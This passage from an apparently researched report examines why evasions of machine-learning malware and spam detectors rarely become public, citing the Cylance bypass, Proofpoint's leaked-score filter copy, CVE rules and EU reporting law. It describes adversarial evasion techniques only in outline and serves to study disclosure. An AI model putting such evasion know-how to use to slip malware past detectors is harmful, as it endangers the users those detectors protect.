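A vendor can also repair a model without announcing it. Cylance heard about the bypass on 18 July, the day the researchers went public, and released a fix on 21 July. The fix added checks for tampering, made the model detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes the company's statement that it could deploy the changes automatically through its cloud service, so customers had nothing to install. If Cylance had caught a criminal using the bypass before the researchers found it, it could have made the same repair and the public might never have known.

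Security companies also have reasons to publish, since a report on a new attack can bring them press coverage and customers. CrowdStrike's *Hardening Neural Networks for Computer Security Against Adversarial Attack* describes how text appended to a program can mislead a file classifier, then presents a training method that makes the classifier more resistant. The article demonstrated the company's skill while disclosing a weakness in this kind of model.

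Competitors also make it harder for a vendor to keep an attack quiet. Security companies collect many of the same samples, and some examine mail that a rival's filter has passed, as Proofpoint did with Microsoft's filter. But a competitor cannot see the score that another company's model gave a file, so it can show that the product missed the file but not that someone designed the file to fool the model.

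### What has reached the public

If vendors prefer to publish their successes, the known cases should include many attacks that they caught and few that got through.

| Case | Who made it public | What became known about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Rabbit ransomware (2017) | Microsoft | It missed the file on nine machines, then blocked it |
| Cerber packaging (2017) | Trend Micro | Nothing about how Trend Micro's own model scored the files |
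| False reports to Gmail (2017–18) | A Google researcher | Spammers tried to shift the filter; effect not reported |
| Malware with clean features (2019) | Microsoft | Ordinary models missed some malware; a new model blocked it |
| Cylance bypass (2019) | Outside researchers | The product failed, and Cylance changed the model |
| Copy of Proofpoint's filter (2019) | Outside researchers | The filter leaked its scores |
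| Phishing pages with altered logos (2022) | Researchers, two of them from the vendor | The detector was unsure about the pages |
| Hidden text in phishing emails (2026) | Sublime Security | It caught the published examples |

Vendors sometimes admit failures. Microsoft published the exact scores that let the 2017 ransomware run, which is more detail about a model than most incident reports include. But in both of its cases, Microsoft could also report a success. No vendor in the table describes criminals beating its model for months.

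This pattern is consistent with vendors holding back embarrassing cases. It would also appear if they seldom discovered a failure until they could fix it, since a newer model or a second layer often reveals the failure.

### Why a blind spot seldom gets a CVE number

Ordinary software flaws have an established public catalogue, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system. It gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number and a short record, so that people know they are discussing the same one. Participation is voluntary. Many vendors assign the numbers for their own products, and they normally get the first chance to decide whether a reported problem deserves one.

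The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, advise against treating the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. They allow exceptions where the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific flaw. The 2024 version had similar advice, with an exception for a product that explicitly claims to detect a pattern but fails to do so.

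A practical argument for this policy is that antivirus products miss new malware every day, and a separate number for each miss would make it harder to find the flaws that customers can fix. The policy is also only a recommendation. Under the same rules, the organisations that assign numbers should accept a vendor's judgement that its product has a vulnerability, so a vendor that wanted a number for a blind spot could probably get one.

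#### Cylance and the general warning

The Cylance bypass never received a CVE number, although the company called it a vulnerability. CERT/CC still published a note about the flaw on 1 August 2019, and the next day the US cybersecurity agency CISA directed users to that note in an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

According to the note, the bypass reportedly worked on about 85 percent of the malicious files tested, and on 50 percent in Cylance's internal tests. Cylance told CERT/CC that it had fully fixed the problem, but CERT/CC recommended extra layers of defence because it was unclear whether the patch would stop similar methods.

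In March 2020, CERT/CC issued a broader warning about models trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, and classified their tendency to make errors under attack as a vulnerability in the algorithm. An attacker who can interact with such a model can always fool it with enough effort. In known cases, this took from seconds to weeks of computing time. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution, but recommended training models on adversarial examples and surrounding them with other defences.

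CERT/CC notified no vendors because the warning does not describe a particular product. CERT/CC also observed that vendors tend not to disclose which algorithms they use, so customers who read the warning may not be able to tell whether it applies to their product. No single company has a reason to announce a weakness that affects almost every neural network.

#### The Proofpoint exception

Eleven days after that warning, the flaw that had let researchers copy Proofpoint's email filter using the scores in message headers received the identifier CVE-2019-20634. Its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (NVD, 2020), lists MITRE as the source but gives no reason for treating the case as a vulnerability.

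The most likely reason is that Proofpoint's filter was leaking information, a familiar kind of software flaw, and customers could stop the leak by changing their settings. Fixing the Cylance bypass required changing the model itself. The Proofpoint number also dates from four years before the 2024 rules took effect.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the flaw's severity as low (3.7). According to the company, the copied engine detected only spam, and the score in the headers was an interim figure that the product did not use directly to block messages. Most customers also had a newer engine that updated its scoring for each recipient. Proofpoint recommended a setting that would stop mail to invalid addresses from triggering bounce messages that contained scores, and explained how to remove the scores from all messages.

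Proofpoint had an obvious interest in making the flaw sound minor, but it still told customers which engine the attack affects, what the attack assumes and how to make it harder. Vendors rarely publish that much about a weakness in a model. In this case, Proofpoint had a specific public record to respond to.

Proofpoint (2020) also issued an advisory and a CVE number for a more ordinary flaw, in which badly formed messages let malicious attachments bypass scanning. Both flaws could help an attacker get email past the product, but only the second was a plain programming error, the kind the CVE system handles easily.

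#### A number withdrawn in 2026

A recent case shows how narrow the exceptions are. Christopher Aziz reported that a ZIP archive with a false header could hide malware from antivirus scanners. CERT/CC notified 29 vendors in January 2026, reserved a CVE number and published the report on 9 March. It later retracted the report and reclassified the trick as obfuscation. Its *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026) explains that standard tools could not open the archives either, so an attacker would need a special program to recover the malware. GCVE's *CVE-2026-0866* (2026) records the rejection of the number on 18 March.

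The trick involved how scanners read archives, not a learned model. But by the same reasoning, a program padded with text to lower a classifier's score would probably also count as obfuscation.

Of the 29 vendors, only Cisco gave CERT/CC a statement. Cisco confirmed that its ClamAV scanner could not read such files and called the report a suggestion for hardening the product. The other 28 may have stayed silent because they saw no vulnerability to discuss, rather than out of reluctance. CERT/CC later concluded that there was no vulnerability.

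#### Finding the cases that do have numbers

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that poisoning and evasion fall outside CVE and calls for better ways to share information about them. NVIDIA argues that a CVE number should usually go to the software that loads a model, not the model itself.

Even the few cases with CVE numbers are hard to find. To study AI-related CVE records from 2021 to 2025, Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, had to build a system of AI agents to separate attacks on models from supply-chain flaws and records unrelated to AI. A companion catalogue of weakness types has a class for recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs badly, as Cisco has described. But the US database files the Proofpoint flaw under "Incorrect Comparison", so a search for that class would miss it.

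### What the law requires

Data-breach laws mostly place the duty to report on the organisation that lost the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, that organisation must normally notify its regulator within 72 hours. It must describe the breach and its likely consequences, but it doesn't have to explain why an antivirus product missed a file, and it seldom knows. The product's vendor has no comparable duty unless the breach also affected personal data the vendor held.

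The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers antivirus software. Since 11 September 2026, it has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller notice within 72 hours.

It is less clear whether a model's blind spot counts as a vulnerability under the Act. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A vendor could argue that every detector misses some malware and that the CVE rules do not normally treat a miss as a vulnerability. The duty to report also applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so a vendor that never investigates its misses may have nothing to report.

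The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the vendor must also inform affected users, but neither step guarantees a public record. The known attacks on machine learning detectors predate the reporting duty, so it cannot yet have changed how many of them vendors disclose.

The EU AI Act is less relevant. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position* that it defines reportable incidents by their harm, not by the security failure behind them. The provision they cite covers providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which excludes a typical antivirus maker. The Act also requires incident reporting for high-risk systems, including safety components of critical infrastructure, but its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

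### Sharing in confidence

A company that will not disclose an attack publicly might still describe it in private. Bieringer and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws in June 2025. Five relied on public material such as research papers and news stories, three accepted direct submissions, and only one used anonymous reports.

Companies face several obstacles to sharing details of attacks. Reproducing an attack may require the model and its data, which companies protect as intellectual property. The AI team and the security team may each assume that the other is responsible for reporting. For ordinary flaws, researchers usually give the vendor time to release a fix before they publish, but a weakness in a model may have no complete fix. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that companies release attack inputs in batches, or keep their own model secret by demonstrating the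 cause of an incident on a public one.

Some of these obstacles are smaller for antivirus companies than for other businesses that use AI, because security vendors already exchange malicious files in large numbers. To make a sample useful as evidence of ML-specific evasion, a vendor would only have to add its model's score for the file and its reasons for suspecting a deliberate attack. It could do this without revealing the model, although publishing scores for many files would help someone who wanted to copy the model.

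MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing scheme in 2024 so that organisations could exchange anonymised reports. Bieringer and colleagues identify it as the only approach focused on reporting AI security incidents. Cunningham and Dotter, describing the related Secure AI project, mention a first "Rapid Response Report", part of a process for analysing major AI incidents quickly, but give no figure for incidents shared in confidence. Participants could therefore know of many attacks on detectors beyond the three in ATLAS, or of none.

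### What practitioners report

Surveys can help to separate concealment from ignorance, since people may reveal in an anonymous questionnaire what their employer would not announce.

| Study | Design | Relevant finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues (2020) | Interviews with 28 organisations | Most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their models |
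| Grosse and colleagues (2022) | Anonymous survey of 139 practitioners | Some evasion and poisoning, but ordinary security incidents were more common |
| Mink and colleagues (2023) | Interviews with 21 practitioners | None monitored their models for attacks |
| Grosse and colleagues (2024) | Anonymous survey of 271 practitioners | About a third of models were open enough for an outsider to attempt evasion without knowing their internals |

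The finding from Kumar and colleagues appears here as summarised in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026).

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that some attacks never become public. The researchers wanted to estimate incidents that the media had not covered, and participants reported evasion and poisoning. But only 10.8 percent of them, about 15 people, worked in IT security. Participants also tended to confuse attacks with accidental failures, so some of the reported incidents may not have involved an attacker.

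Among the ten people who declined to take part and gave a reason, lack of knowledge or interest was much more common than secrecy. Nine looked at the questionnaire and decided that they knew too little, had no exposure to the topic or did not find it relevant to their field. One refused because of confidentiality. Ten people are too few to establish a ratio, and people with a secret to protect may never have replied.

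*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) found even less awareness. Almost none of the interviewees had tested a model against attacks before releasing it, and several considered machine learning and security completely separate fields. A company with so little awareness would not notice an attack, so it would have none to conceal. But the researchers recruited data scientists and engineers through a freelancing site, and most worked on tasks such as sales forecasting or document analysis. None listed malware, phishing or spam detection. Antivirus companies employ people to study attackers, so they are probably more aware of attacks than these interviews suggest.

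*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these surveys. About 37 of its 271 participants worked in cybersecurity. The researchers asked how detectable attacks would be, on a scale up to 100, but the answers spread so evenly around 50 that they left the question out of their analysis. Many participants may have been guessing.

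Grosse and colleagues suggest that limited access to models could help explain why so few incidents become known. In their sample, 48.1 percent of respondents said outsiders could not query the model at all. This explanation fits antivirus software poorly, because anyone who buys a copy can test files against it.

More recent work does not establish how often companies suffer such attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* tests hypotheses about what worries practitioners and which policies their companies follow. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that attacks on machine-learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise, which suggests that practitioners are unaware of attacks more than that anyone is concealing them.

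*When Your AI Becomes a Target*, which collected 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new ones, found that public accounts tend to omit crucial information about the company and its AI application. This makes it hard to study what the attackers wanted.

### How much reluctance could explain

The earlier calculation of unseen attacks used invented rates of 30 percent for noticing an attack, 5 percent for recognising that it targeted a model, and 10 percent for publishing it. At those rates, 10,000 attacks on models would divide as follows.

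| What happens to the attack | Number |
|---|---|
| Nobody notices it | 7,000 |
| Someone notices it but does not recognise the target | 2,850 |
| Someone recognises it but does not publish | 135 |
| Someone publishes it | 15 |

In this example, vendors withhold nine out of every ten cases they understand, but those 135 cases make up only 1.4 percent of the attacks missing from the public record. If defenders recognised half of the attacks they noticed, withheld cases would make up about 14 percent. Full disclosure would still multiply the number of published cases by ten in either example.

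Concealment and ignorance are also harder to separate in practice than in the table. A vendor that expects no benefit from publishing has less reason to pay analysts to find out why its model missed a file, so there may be no report to suppress.

Direct evidence of suppressed cases is scarce because it would have to come from former employees, leaked documents or court records. The closest example is the doctored clean files of 2012 and 2013. According to Kaspersky, vendors discussed them privately almost two years before the Reuters story. The industry could evidently discuss such attacks for a long time without much public attention, although this case did eventually become public.

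Vendors' reluctance to disclose attacks probably explains the missing details in known cases better than it explains why so few cases are known. Google's researcher did not report whether the false votes let more spam through, and the 2022 phishing study did not report whether customers could open the suspicious pages. Both companies disclosed the attempts but not these outcomes, which they were well placed to check and might have found embarrassing.
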